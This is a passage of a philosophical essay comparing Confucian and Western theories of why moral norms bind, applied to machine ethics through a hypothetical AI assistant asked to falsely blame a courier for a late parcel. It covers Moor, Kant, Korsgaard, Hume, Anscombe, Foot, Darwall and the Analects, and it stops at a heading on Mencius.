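# Confucian and Western accounts of normativity in machine ethics

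## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics studies how artificial systems should decide and act when something moral is at stake. Most designs borrow from Kant's ethics of duty, from utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce, or from Aristotle's account of the virtues. A smaller group of philosophers and roboticists works from Confucianism, the tradition of ethical and political thought traced to Confucius, who lived in China in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE. Comparing the Western and Confucian approaches means comparing their answers to the old philosophical question of why a moral demand binds the person who faces it. Designers meet this question as soon as a machine has grounds to do something other than what its user told it to.

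Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI assistant to write to a customer whose parcel is a week late, and to blame the courier. The assistant can see from the order records that nobody in the shop ever packed the parcel. It could write the email as told, or refuse. It could also point out that the parcel was never packed, suggest a truthful apology instead, and then comply or refuse if the owner insists. Confucian writers call speaking up in this way remonstrance, the duty to object respectfully when a parent, ruler or superior is about to do wrong.

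The question of what the assistant should do is easily confused with the question of why any rule should bind anybody. A company could settle the first by decree, with a line in the software that forbids false statements to customers. But if the owner asks "Who says I can't blame the courier?" and hears that it's company policy, the owner can ask why the policy matters, and then ask the same about the law and good manners. An engineer can finish a working product without answering this second question, but the answer matters when rules don't cover a case or conflict with each other. Someone who thinks honesty is binding because lies hurt customers will probably allow a lie that hurts no one, while someone who thinks a trader owes customers the truth will not allow it.

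The owner is asking about what is usually called normativity, the feature of a standard that gives someone reason to act rather than merely describing what people do. *Normativity in Metaethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who thinks "I shouldn't drink another Dr. Pepper. I've had two already". Only the first sentence guides action. Defining normativity by reasons has been the most popular approach in recent years, and Laitinen's *Varieties of Normativity* quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for the view that everything normative is so through its connection with reasons. Some philosophers start instead from value or from what is fitting.

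A custom is different, because "Shops in this trade usually blame the courier" could be true without giving the owner any reason to do it. Customs that people back with approval and blame are a harder case. Kelly, Westra and Setman, in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, describe norms as the social rules for what a community's members may, must or must not do, and note that humans learn and enforce them from an early age. Such rules plainly influence people, but it is a further question whether they give people reasons worth heeding. Chess players have a reason to castle early, and visitors to Rome have a reason of etiquette to do as the Romans do, yet neither reason seems to have the claim on anyone that loyalty to a friend has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics*, Mozi, a critic of the Confucians who probably lived in the fifth century BCE, also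 doubted the authority of custom. He argued that every tradition was once new, and that a practice with no authority when it was new can't acquire any just by getting older.

A norm is also different from a preference. The owner would prefer not to look careless, but that is a fact about the owner. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, norms set standards that outlast one person's momentary wishes and apply to anyone in the same position. Norms can also be violated, whereas physical forces cannot. Some norms do depend on what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* borrows an example from the philosopher G. H. von Wright: if you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it. If you don't want that, the "ought" no longer applies. An obligation, by contrast, is a demand that holds whether or not the agent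 wants to meet it. Kant's tests, like some other Western theories, are meant to explain obligations.

### Machines that take morality into account

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account in what it does. The most common way to classify these agents comes from the American philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) divides them into four groups. Ethical-impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built in, usually for safety or security, as when a cash machine checks the balance and limits the daily withdrawal. Explicit ethical agents identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and find reasonable resolutions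 when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do all that and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Most of the argument in machine ethics depends on the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An email program that never falsely blames the courier because it can only copy delivery details from the order records is an implicit agent. An explicit agent could write the false sentence, but declines to because of what it has worked out about honesty, the customer and the owner's instructions. In Moor's terms, the explicit agent acts *from* ethics, while the implicit agent acts merely *according to* it. If a norm is something an agent can violate, then the implicit program's designers are under a norm but the program itself is not.

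Moor wanted the field to aim at explicit agents and thought that consciousness could wait, since a chess program plays well without it. He proposed testing a machine's competence by asking for its justifications and comparing them with those of good human decision-makers. This test was more demanding in 2009, when he called sophisticated explicit agents futuristic, than it is for language models that can produce a persuasive justification for nearly anything. He also distinguished competence from authority. Even if a robot were quite able to choose someone's dinner, that person could justifiably prefer to choose it themselves. Critics have challenged the classification itself. In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, a response to an earlier article by Moor, Wandmacher (2016) argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. The four classes remain in use, and Czyszczoń (2025)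 reassesses their value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

The top-down way to build an explicit agent is to choose moral rules, formalise them and program them in. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the standard example: a robot may not injure a human or through inaction allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In the case of the late parcel, the laws seem to require the robot to write the email, since a small lie about a courier hardly injures the customer. In other cases, the laws demand too much if applied strictly. Moor points out that the first law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with any plan that carries some risk.

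In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, feedback or interactions with people, and its developers hope it acquires good dispositions. Moor mentioned neural networks and genetic algorithms as possible methods, though he guessed that a large hand-written script might work best. Today's language models learn most of what they do, and some developers also train them on a written statement of values, so the bottom-up and top-down approaches are no longer strict alternatives.

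Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, classifies Confucian designs as bottom-up because the system would learn the duties of particular roles and relationships, whereas a top-down design gives it general principles. This fairly describes what Confucian roboticists hope for, but it less obviously fits the Confucian classics, which contain many rules, including some about the colour of the trim on a gentleman's clothes.

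### The Confucian texts and five of their terms

The *Analects* is a collection of short sayings and conversations of Confucius, whose traditional dates are 551–479 BCE. He didn't write it. A first-century CE account credits his students and their students, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* reports serious doubts: the historian Zhu Weizheng pointed out in 1986 that nobody seems to quote the book by name before the second century BCE, and three excavated copies date from around the middle of the first century BCE. The *Mencius* presents the teachings of Mencius (traditionally 372–289 BCE), who argued that human nature contains the beginnings of virtue. Xunzi, a thinker of the third century BCE, disagreed with him about that. Xunzi's dates are uncertain. Shen (2014), in *Dao Companion to Classical Confucian Philosophy*, gives 325–238 BCE, and the Internet Encyclopedia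 of Philosophy's *Chinese Philosophy* gives 310–220 BCE. Tradition credits the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a short treatise, to Confucius's grandson Zisi (483–402 BCE).

The Neo-Confucians, writing more than a thousand years later, read these works through a theory of the cosmos that the early texts don't spell out. Zhu Xi (1130–1200) grouped the *Analects*, the *Mencius*, the *Doctrine of the Mean* and the *Great Learning* as the Four Books, which students across China, Korea and Japan then read with his commentary. Wang Yangming (1472–1529) is the other main Neo-Confucian thinker on moral knowledge.

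Ren (仁), translated as benevolence or humaneness, is care for others that starts in close relationships and extends to other people. In *Analects* 12.22, Confucius tells a student that ren is to care for people. In 1.2, his disciple You Ruo calls good conduct toward parents and siblings the root of ren. The word can also mean complete virtue, the condition of having every good quality, so some translators write "benevolence" and others "Goodness".

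Yi (義) is righteousness or appropriateness. It means doing what fits one's position and the situation, and refusing to do what would be shameful. In the *Analects* it comes up mostly when someone could gain money or rank. Confucius would rather eat coarse rice and sleep on his bent arm than get rich by violating it (7.16).

Li (禮) is ritual and propriety, the shared forms of conduct from ancestral sacrifice to everyday manners. (The Neo-Confucian term for principle, 理, is a different word also spelled "li" in English.) Much of li is custom, but Confucius didn't treat every custom as binding. In Analects 9.3, he goes along with people who wear a cheaper silk ceremonial cap instead of the traditional linen one. But he still follows the old form of bowing before climbing the steps to the ruler's dais, although others now bow after. He probably distinguishes the two changes because a cheaper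 cap doesn't lessen the respect a ceremony expresses, while the late bow presumes a permission that the ruler hasn't given.

Zhi (智) is wisdom. Confucius explains it as knowing others, which includes telling the straight from the crooked, and Mencius says it grows from the capacity to tell right from wrong. Shu (恕) is reciprocity, which means not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself (12.2). The shop owner can apply it without any theory, because they would be annoyed to get such an email from a supplier.

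These English glosses already carry Western theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (2015, revised October 2025) warns that readers draw conclusions from the English word that the Chinese one doesn't support. Translating tian (天) as "Heaven" brings in a theology, though the word also covers sky and nature. Translating yi as "righteousness" makes it sound like one character trait, but the entry takes it to be closer to "morality" in general, so that Confucians and their rivals were arguing over what yi consists in. The entry would therefore read the common pair *renyi* as "benevolence morality", a single thing. That reading goes too far for Mencius, who gives ren and yi separate roots in human nature, compassion for ren and shame for yi. The general warning still holds, and it applies to titles too, since "the Mean" suggests Aristotle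 and other translators prefer *Centrality and Commonality*.

Larger labels cause the same trouble. Many scholars call Confucianism a virtue ethics, but the philosopher Roger Ames objects that this label assumes a Western picture of separate individuals with traits of their own. He proposes role ethics instead, the reading on which duties come from lived roles such as child, friend or minister. But a text may contain an idea it has no word for. Erin Cline, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* discusses, finds a concept of justice in the *Analects*, which has no term for it.

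### What it would mean for the traditions to agree

People who say that Confucius and some Western philosopher agree can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Two ethical accounts agree in verdict when they approve the same acts. Mencius describes a man who sees a small child about to fall into a well, and a Kantian, a utilitarian and a Confucian will all tell him to grab the child. Some agreement of this kind is almost guaranteed. The philosopher David Cooper has argued that we couldn't even recognise another culture's beliefs as moral ones unless we shared many of them. Agreement in verdict can also hide differences in how much weight each account gives a duty. Plenty of cultures tell people to honour their parents, but in *Analects* 8.3 a dying disciple of Confucius has his students inspect his hands and feet, to show that he has kept his body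 whole as a duty to the parents who gave it to him.

Agreement in structure means that both traditions use the same kinds of moral concept. The usual example is shu and the Golden Rule of the Gospels, since under both, people consult their own wishes to work out how to treat someone else. This example needs some caution because a few scholars, including E. Bruce Brooks, suspect that later editors inserted the shu passages into the *Analects*, and because the habit of reading those passages as abstract principles comes partly from the Bible.

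Agreement in source means that Confucian and Western accounts give the same explanation of why norms bind. Leibniz claimed roughly this when, relying on reports from Jesuit missionaries, he praised Confucius for discovering universal natural laws through reason. Mencius traces the beginnings of virtue to tian, which resembles the Christian idea that God wrote a law into human nature. But tian in these texts may be an impersonal ordering force, in which case the resemblance comes mostly from how the word is translated.

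All three comparisons depend on there being two positions to compare, which is only loosely true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, "Western" covers at least eight families of explanation for normativity, including ones based on desires, self-legislation, the nature of agency and natural function, as well as error theory, which holds that no normative claim is true. "Confucian" is no more precise. It is the usual translation of *ru*, a word older than Confucius for experts in ritual and music, and the encyclopedia's entry on Confucius avoids the term "Confucian" as ill-defined.

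Confucians disagree even about remonstrance. In *Analects* 4.18 Confucius tells children to object gently when they think a parent is wrong. In most translations he adds that a child who fails to persuade should not oppose the parent, though the Chinese may instead mean that the child should keep trying. The *Record of Ritual* requires obedience once persuasion has failed. Xunzi holds that the best conduct puts what is moral above what one's father wants, and that it can be right to disobey an order when obeying would disgrace the family. So an instruction to "be Confucian" doesn't settle whether the assistant should write the shop owner's email. And since these passages are about sons, someone would first have to say what position a shop's software holds toward the shop's owner.

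## What makes an obligation binding in Western moral philosophy

The shop owner who asks "Who says I can't blame the courier?" may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation is fairly easy to give: parents and teachers trained the owner to feel bad about lying, because people who constantly deceive each other can't live together. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that such an explanation can be true and still leave a person with no reason to behave well. Her example is the satirist Bernard Mandeville's suggestion that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Anyone who came to believe this would know where morality came from but would probably stop making sacrifices for it. They would still want to know why they must do the right thing when it's hard, which Korsgaard calls the normative question.

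One answer is that an obligation binds because somebody with authority has commanded it. Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf held this view in the seventeenth century, though neither thought that God or a sovereign could make just anything right. They thought people could already work out by reason which rules make social life possible, and that a command made those rules law rather than just good advice. Korsgaard compares this to a logic course that her department requires. Philosophy students elsewhere may have equally good reasons to study logic, but she can't require them to. Her own students may see the point of the course or fear losing their degree, but the requirement is itself a reason to take it.

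If obligations come from a lawgiver, someone can ask why they must obey the lawgiver. If the answer is that they agreed to, they can ask why they must keep agreements. Realists such as Samuel Clarke, writing in the early eighteenth century, stopped this questioning by holding that some things are simply obligatory, and that this is a fact like any other. Korsgaard replies that people believe in such facts only because they already trust morality's claims, so citing the facts doesn't help someone who has begun to doubt those claims. Kant's solution was that the people bound by the moral law also give it to themselves.

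### The lying promise

Kant holds that everything in nature follows laws, but only rational beings can act on their *idea* of a law. He calls this ability the will. A person may repay a loan because they think people ought to repay loans, whereas a stone falls without any idea of gravity. For Kant, obligation is the relation between a law of reason and a will that can fail to follow it, so "ought" doesn't apply to a perfectly good being, who would do everything morality requires automatically. He calls an "ought" hypothetical if it depends on something the agent wants, such as a warm hut, and categorical if it doesn't.

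Kant's best-known illustration, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a man who needs money but knows he can't repay a loan. He also knows nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it.

A man considering a false promise first states his maxim, the principle he would act on: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I never will." The maxim has to include his purpose, because the same act can be right or wrong depending on why someone does it. Korsgaard illustrates this with Plato's example of a borrowed weapon, which it is right to keep because the owner has gone mad but wrong to keep because one would like to have it.

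Next he imagines that the maxim is a law of nature, so that everyone who needs money makes false promises. Then he asks whether acting on the maxim in that world would get him what he wants. It would not, because his plan depends on a lender believing him, and lenders there would not believe a needy borrower's promise. He would have to will both that his promise gets him the money and that he lives in a world where such promises get nobody anything.

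In Kant's example of the false promise, the contradiction shows that the borrower is relying on other people to follow a rule from which he exempts himself. Kant's objection doesn't depend on the lie ruining the credit system, which one lie almost certainly won't do. The shop owner's maxim of blaming the courier for the shop's own delays fails for the same reason, because customers would stop believing the excuse if every shop used it. Other maxims could be universal laws, but nobody could consistently want them to be. Kant's example is never helping anyone, which a person can't will because they will sometimes need help. He thinks the duty to help is looser than the duty not to make false promises, since it leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much.

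Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), objected that the test is useless unless someone stipulates which descriptions of an action are relevant. The owner could adopt the maxim "I will blame the courier whenever a parcel of candles for Leeds is exactly seven days late", and if every shop did that, hardly anyone would notice. Kantians usually reply that the test applies to the maxim a person is actually acting on, and the parcel's contents, destination and exact delay are nobody's reasons for lying. I think this reply rules out such narrow maxims to the extent that people are honest with themselves about their motives, which they often aren't.

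In a second formula, Kant tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary exchanges, such as customers paying couriers to deliver parcels, because the couriers agree to them. But the lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because a lender who knew the promise was false wouldn't be making a loan at all. This formula identifies the lender as the person the lie wrongs, whereas the universal law test can seem to check only whether the liar is consistent.

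Kant's explanation of why anyone must obey the categorical imperative depends on freedom. In Korsgaard's reconstruction, a free will can't take its law from anything outside itself, and Kant counts the person's own desires as outside. It also needs some law, because without one it would be choosing for no reason. It must therefore give itself a law, and the only requirement at the outset is that it be a law. The categorical imperative tells people to act only on maxims they could will as laws, which a free will must already do. On this account, the demand to comply comes from the person's own rational will.

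Anscombe thought that legislating for oneself was as absurd as calling every decision a vote that passes one to nil. Kant wasn't fully satisfied with his derivation either, and three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he treated our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no proof from freedom. Korsgaard finds a different gap, which is that the argument so far doesn't show that the law must cover all rational beings, as the moral law does. It could cover only the desire of the moment, or one person's interests over a lifetime.

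### From reflection to humanity

She tries to close this gap with an argument that starts from an ordinary fact about human minds. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Other animals, on her account, simply act on the desire.
2. Someone who has asked this question can't go ahead until they have an answer. They need a reason, and a desire counts as a reason if they still endorse it after reflection.
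3. To decide which desires to endorse, they need a principle, and they regard the principle they choose by as an expression of who they are. They therefore need a "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves and think their actions worth doing.
4. Practical identities give people reasons, and they also rule things out. A person has an obligation when they can't do something and still be who they take themselves to be.
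5. Most practical identities are optional, since a person can stop being a shopkeeper, a Catholic or someone's friend. But nobody can opt out of needing *some* practical identity, because the need comes from being a reflective animal, which is what a human being is.
6. Someone who treats a particular identity as a source of reasons must therefore also value the humanity that makes them need one.
7. So anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity for its own sake.

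The fourth step fits how people talk. "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" needs no "ought", because the obligation is part of the role, and a Confucian might say something similar about a minister or a son. The step also gives Korsgaard an answer to Anscombe's joke about voting. People can ignore their better judgment, but they feel guilt and regret when they do, and she takes this as a sign that they already accept its authority.

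The same step also allows some unpleasant obligations. G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who could no more live with himself after sparing a victim than a decent person could after killing one. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a real obligation, though one he would give up if he reflected far enough. Her reply therefore depends heavily on the fifth and sixth steps, which are supposed to lead him from his code to the value of humanity. She supports them with an argument about communitarians, who hold that people need ties to particular families and traditions. She argues that a communitarian who defends these ties because human beings need them is speaking for human beings in general, not only as a member of one community. This seems right about communitarians who write philosophy. But the Mafioso may never ask why human beings need codes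 of honour, and even if he did, he could conclude that he needs one without concluding that his victims matter.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), Thomas Nagel questioned the earlier steps of Korsgaard's argument. He asked why the reflective self has to decide anything, rather than just watch what the rest of the person does, and why, if it does decide, it must do so for reasons that hold generally. The first question has force because people sometimes watch themselves do things, such as overeat, without seeming to decide to. Korsgaard can answer that watching is also a choice once someone is deliberating, but this applies only to people who are already deliberating, and her argument requires that people cannot avoid deliberating.

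Even if all seven steps hold, the argument still has to get from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours. Korsgaard admits that consistency isn't enough, because I can accept that your humanity gives *you* reasons without accepting that it gives me any. Her solution borrows Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could understand. She thinks the same is true of reasons. If someone calls your name as you walk past, you can keep walking, but you'll be ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them at least a "Sorry, I'm late". The example illustrates how other people get into our deliberations, but a call may only create a small claim to be answered, and a lender needs a much bigger one.

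### Why be an agent at all?

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind people because following them is part of being an agent. The rules of chess are similar, in that someone who keeps moving their rook diagonally isn't really playing chess. But the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play.

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch argued that the rules of agency don't themselves give anyone a reason to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim constitutivists think agents must have. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it can't count as acting unless it aims to constitute itself as a unified person, it can reply that she may classify its movements however she likes, and ask why it should care about being an agent. To answer, the constitutivist needs a reason that doesn't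 come from the rules of agency, but constitutivists had hoped to do without such a reason.

Luca Ferrero, in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, all other activities fall within agency, including playing chess, running a shop, and deciding to give either up. Second, agency can't be assessed from outside. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth the time, but someone who asks whether there is a reason to be an agent is weighing reasons, and so is still an agent. This is true even of a person considering suicide, who is trying to work out whether they have good enough reason to end their life.

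Beings that really are indifferent to agency do exist, but they don't argue. If one of them happened to produce the shmagent's speech, Ferrero says, it would matter no more than if a parrot did. (Chatbots can now produce the speech on request, which makes the parrot a less comfortable example than it was in 2009.)

Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. Even if the shmagent can't leave the game, he suggests, it can play half-heartedly, like someone forced to play chess at gunpoint who doesn't care about winning. Ferrero answers that the person at gunpoint is only pretending to play chess, and that only an agent can pretend, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

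I think Ferrero is right that the shmagent can't be a party to the debate. He concedes that this disarms one kind of sceptic without proving them wrong, which matters because being unable to leave a game doesn't obviously give its rules any authority. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), doubts that constitutivists need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. On this view, the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents. That may well be so, but Ferrero sets aside the question of which norms follow from agency, and this is the one the lender would care about. A competent swindler plans ahead, weighs reasons and can defend his choices, and it still has to be shown what in the idea of agency he violates, if anything.

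### Sentiment and welfare

David Hume would have thought these arguments give reason too large a role. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he argued that moral judgments move people to act, that reason alone never does, and that moral judgments therefore can't be conclusions of reason alone. The borrower can work out by reason that the lender will be ruined, but has to feel something for that to count against the lie.

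For Hume, moral approval and disapproval come from sympathy, our tendency to pick up other people's pleasures and pains. We sympathise more with friends and neighbours, so we correct for this bias by considering how someone's character affects the people around them, whoever they are. A trait is a vice if it arouses disapproval from that shared point of view.

Hume thought promises needed an extra explanation, because a form of words doesn't naturally move anyone. In his account, people invented promising because they wanted to exchange favours over time, and needed a way for a speaker to risk losing others' trust if they didn't do their part. The convention began in self-interest, and people then came to disapprove of those who break it out of sympathy with everyone who relies on it. Hume and Kant both noticed that a lying promise exploits a practice that other people keep going. Kant concluded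 that the liar can't will his own maxim as a universal law, while Hume concluded that the liar harms a useful practice and that people rightly dislike him for it.

Hume's account is weakest when applied to the "sensible knave", who generally keeps his promises but cheats when he can get away with it. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume admitted that if such a man feels no reluctance, it will be hard to find an argument that satisfies him. He could reply only that honest people have peace of mind and that knaves tend to get overconfident and get caught. Korsgaard reads Hume as asking whether people are better off, all things considered, for having moral feelings. They probably are, but the knave can agree and still ask why he should keep this particular promise. She thinks this problem moves the argument from Hume to Kant, who tested each motive separately.

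A utilitarian would say that a borrower deciding whether to lie to a lender should weigh the lender's loss and the damage to trust against his own relief, and tell the truth unless lying would have the better outcome overall. John Stuart Mill thought the damage to trust would nearly always outweigh the benefit of lying. This account identifies which acts are right, but a borrower could accept the whole calculation and still ask why he must do what is best for everyone.

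Mill discussed what makes morality binding in a separate chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), and his answer was mostly psychological. People do right because they want others to think well of them, because they fear God, or because their conscience hurts when they don't. He argued that every moral theory relies on conscience and that education can attach it to the general welfare, helped by people's natural wish to live in harmony with each other. This explains how someone could come to *feel* bound. Henry Sidgwick also sought a basis in reason, and claimed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that reason can see directly that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. But he also found it reasonable for people to care especially about their own good, and he admitted that he couldn't prove the egoist wrong.

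### A law without a lawgiver

Anscombe thought these philosophers were struggling because they were trying to explain a special moral use of "ought" that had lost its meaning. The everyday use still makes sense. A machine ought to be oiled, for example, because it runs badly without oil. In its moral use, the word implies a verdict, as if a court had found someone guilty.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave a historical explanation of the moral sense of "ought". Christianity took from the Torah the idea that God's law requires people to act well, and over many centuries "ought" came to mean "bound by law". (She also found the idea of divine law in the Stoics.) Then many people stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept the word. She compared this to a society that had abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still called people "criminal" in a special tone of voice. A philosopher there might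 conclude that the word expressed a peculiar feeling, as she thought Hume had concluded about "obligation".

In "Modern Moral Philosophy", Anscombe considered several replacements for God as the source of obligation and rejected nearly all of them. A society's norms can be terrible, and a person's conscience can lead them to do terrible things. Following the laws of nature might lead us to eat the weak. Obligation could rest on a contract, but it's hard to see how people could have signed one without knowing it.

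Anscombe proposed replacing "morally wrong" with words like "unjust" and "untruthful". Suppose I order potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends me a bill. In normal circumstances, I then owe him money, and if I never mean to pay, I'm cheating him. These are facts about what I've done, and stating them doesn't require a special moral "ought".

Anscombe's proposal is appealing because "That's a lie, and it's unfair to the courier" would probably do more to change the shop owner's mind than "that's morally wrong". Critics have disputed her history, especially her reading of medieval writers on obligation, and her argument has no force against someone who believes in divine law, as she did as a Catholic. The bigger problem is that the owner can ask what's so bad about being unfair. Anscombe agreed that this question needs an answer, but she thought the answer would have to come from an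 account of virtue and of what human beings need, which philosophers in 1958 weren't in a position to give.

The model for such an account is Aristotle, whom Anscombe cited as proof that ethics can do without the moral "ought". In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what a good human life is. He argues that when something has a function, being good depends on performing that function well. A good flute player plays the flute well, and a good eye sees well. If human beings have a function, it must be something distinctive of them. Plants also grow and take in food, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves activity guided by reason. He concludes that a good human life consists of rational activity done well, in accordance with virtue, over a whole lifetime.

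On the Aristotelian account, a borrower should be honest because dishonesty makes him a worse human being and gives him a worse life. The argument faces well-known objections. Flute players have a function because people want music, but it isn't clear that human beings are for anything. Nor can it be enough that an activity is distinctively human, since forging signatures is too. Anscombe's comparison with teeth avoids some of these problems. Human beings have a certain number of teeth, which isn't the average number that people have, and the species might similarly "have" certain virtues, so that someone without them lacks something. But she saw that a norm in this sense describes a healthy specimen and is no longer a law. Philosophers still dispute whether a contented cheat lacks anything he needs. Aristotle didn't expect to persuade him, since he thought that only people with a good upbringing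 would benefit from his lectures.

### Etiquette and the amoral man

Philippa Foot attacked the same "ought" with a different argument in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She pointed out that the rules of etiquette, like those of morality, apply regardless of what people want, although philosophers often say that morality differs from etiquette because its demands are categorical. If etiquette says that an invitation written in the third person should get a reply in the third person, the rule still applies to a guest who thinks it's silly. Club rules work the same way.

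Defenders of morality say that it gives everyone a reason to act, whereas a guest can ask why he should bother with the rules for answering invitations. Foot replied that they have to prove this difference, and that until they do, there is no more reason to call moral judgments categorical than to call those rules categorical. On her view, an amoral man who understands that his lie is wrong and tells it anyway is bad, but he needn't be making a mistake in reasoning. People who care about honesty and justice do have reasons to act well, and Foot thought of them as volunteers rather than conscripts.

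I find Foot's view more persuasive as a challenge to Kant than as a picture of morality. It shows that a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to follow it, so Kant needs his argument about the rational will and can't just rely on how moral language sounds. But it also implies, oddly, that the lender's claim on the borrower's honesty gives the borrower a reason only if he cares about honesty or something it would get him. Foot later gave up this view, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued, on Aristotelian lines, that acting justly is part of being a sound human being, much as deep roots are part of being a sound oak.

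### What other people may demand

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that we are obliged to do what other people have the standing to demand of us and to blame us for not doing. Suppose you are standing on my foot. I could try to convince you that my pain is bad and that you are well placed to end it, which would also give a bystander some reason to pull you off. If I instead tell you to get off my foot, I give you a different kind of reason, one that depends on my standing to make the demand and on your being answerable to me. Darwall held that obligations are of this second kind.

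Darwall was developing Mill's remark, in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that we call an act wrong only if we think the person deserves some penalty for it, even if only a bad conscience. Darwall's account also explains why some good arguments for honesty seem to miss the point. If a customer complains about a lie and the business owner apologises because lying proved unprofitable, the customer will feel that the owner hasn't understood the complaint.

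Darwall can also reply to Foot that blaming someone implies they had good enough reason to act differently. It would be strange to say "I blame you for lying, though you had every reason to do it". So if we are right to blame the amoral man, he did have a reason to tell the truth. Foot could answer that perhaps we should condemn him without this kind of blame, as we might condemn a bad knife, but few people could maintain that attitude for long toward someone who had cheated them.

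Darwall answers Anscombe by proposing a new lawgiver. He means all the people who can make demands and answer them, each with the same basic standing, not the society someone happens to live in, whose norms may be vile. He argues that a demand is different from a threat. A mugger only needs me to be afraid, but someone who demands the truth from me assumes that I can accept the demand as legitimate and hold myself to it, and therefore treats me as someone who could make such demands too. Pufendorf had already distinguished obliging people from merely compelling them.

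A sceptic could refuse to make or accept any demands, and then ask why Darwall's argument should apply to him. This is close to Enoch's question about agency but harder to dismiss, because we can at least imagine someone who reasons about everything and never holds anyone responsible. Babies and animals also pose a difficulty, since they can't demand anything. Darwall answers that others can make demands on their behalf, as a trustee does.

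### Who can be under an obligation

These accounts differ over what an agent must be like for an obligation to bind it. Kant's and Korsgaard's agent must be able to step back from an impulse, state the principle it would be acting on, and hold itself to that principle. It must also be capable of failing, because a being that always followed reason would have no obligations. Hume's agent needs sympathy, because a flawless reasoner who felt nothing would know exactly how much the lie would cost the lender and wouldn't mind. The utilitarian standard requires very little of the agent, since an act can have the best consequences whoever performs it, but Mill's explanation of why the standard binds requires the agent to have a conscience. Aristotle's agent must belong to a kind of creature that can live well or badly, and must have had years of practice at living well. Darwall's agent must be able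 to recognise a complaint as legitimate, answer it, and blame itself when the complaint is fair.

Most adults can both reason and feel for other people, so it rarely matters which of these abilities obligation depends on. It does matter for someone who reasons perfectly well but has no feeling for others. Kant would say that such a person is as bound as anyone else. Hume would still consider their character vicious, but could offer them little reason to change. The gap between the two abilities may be even wider in machines.

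## How benevolence and righteousness guide action in the Confucian classics

The early Confucians put thinking and feeling in the same organ, the xin (心), so someone who reasons well but feels nothing for others is an awkward case for them. The word means the physical heart, but the xin also judges, wants and decides, so translators often write "heart-mind". When Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi explain why a person acts well, they usually describe what the heart-mind notices, what it can't bear and what it approves of. They seldom ask in general terms why anyone must be good, but they do give reasons to particular people, such as a king who wants to conquer his neighbours or a student who is tired of mourning. From those reasons, a reader can work out what the three thinkers thought made a norm binding.

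### What Confucius tells his students

In *Analects* 12.1, Confucius tells his student Yan Hui that ren is to restrain oneself and return to ritual. When Yan Hui asks for details, Confucius gives four prohibitions: don't look, listen, speak or move in any way that goes against ritual. If ren is care for other people, this answer makes sense as advice about how to train it. For example, a host who has to wait for the oldest guest to start eating must keep an eye on that guest. After enough dinners, the host will probably notice what older people need without having to try.

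Ritual is not enough on its own. In Analects 3.3, Confucius asks what a person without ren (benevolence) could have to do with ritual, and in 3.26 he can't bear to watch someone perform a rite without respect or attend a funeral without grief. A beginner apparently needs to have some feeling already, which ritual then gives a form that other people can recognise. Confucius also tells Yan Hui that ren comes from oneself rather than from others, which suggests that he wanted more than obedience.

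In 15.24 another student, Zigong, asks for a single word to live by, and Confucius offers shu, the rule against doing to others what one wouldn't want done to oneself. The usual objection is that a convicted thief could argue against being sent to prison because the judge wouldn't want to go there either. The *Great Learning* offers a partial answer by applying the rule to positions, so that one shouldn't treat those below in the way one dislikes being treated by those above. A judge who imagines standing trial would want a fair hearing, which isn't the same as wanting to be let off. But this works only if the judge already has some idea of what people in that position may reasonably expect. Confucius also thought shu was difficult to practice. When Zigong says in 5.12 that he wants to treat others this way, Confucius tells him it is still beyond him.

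### Mencius on the child and the ox

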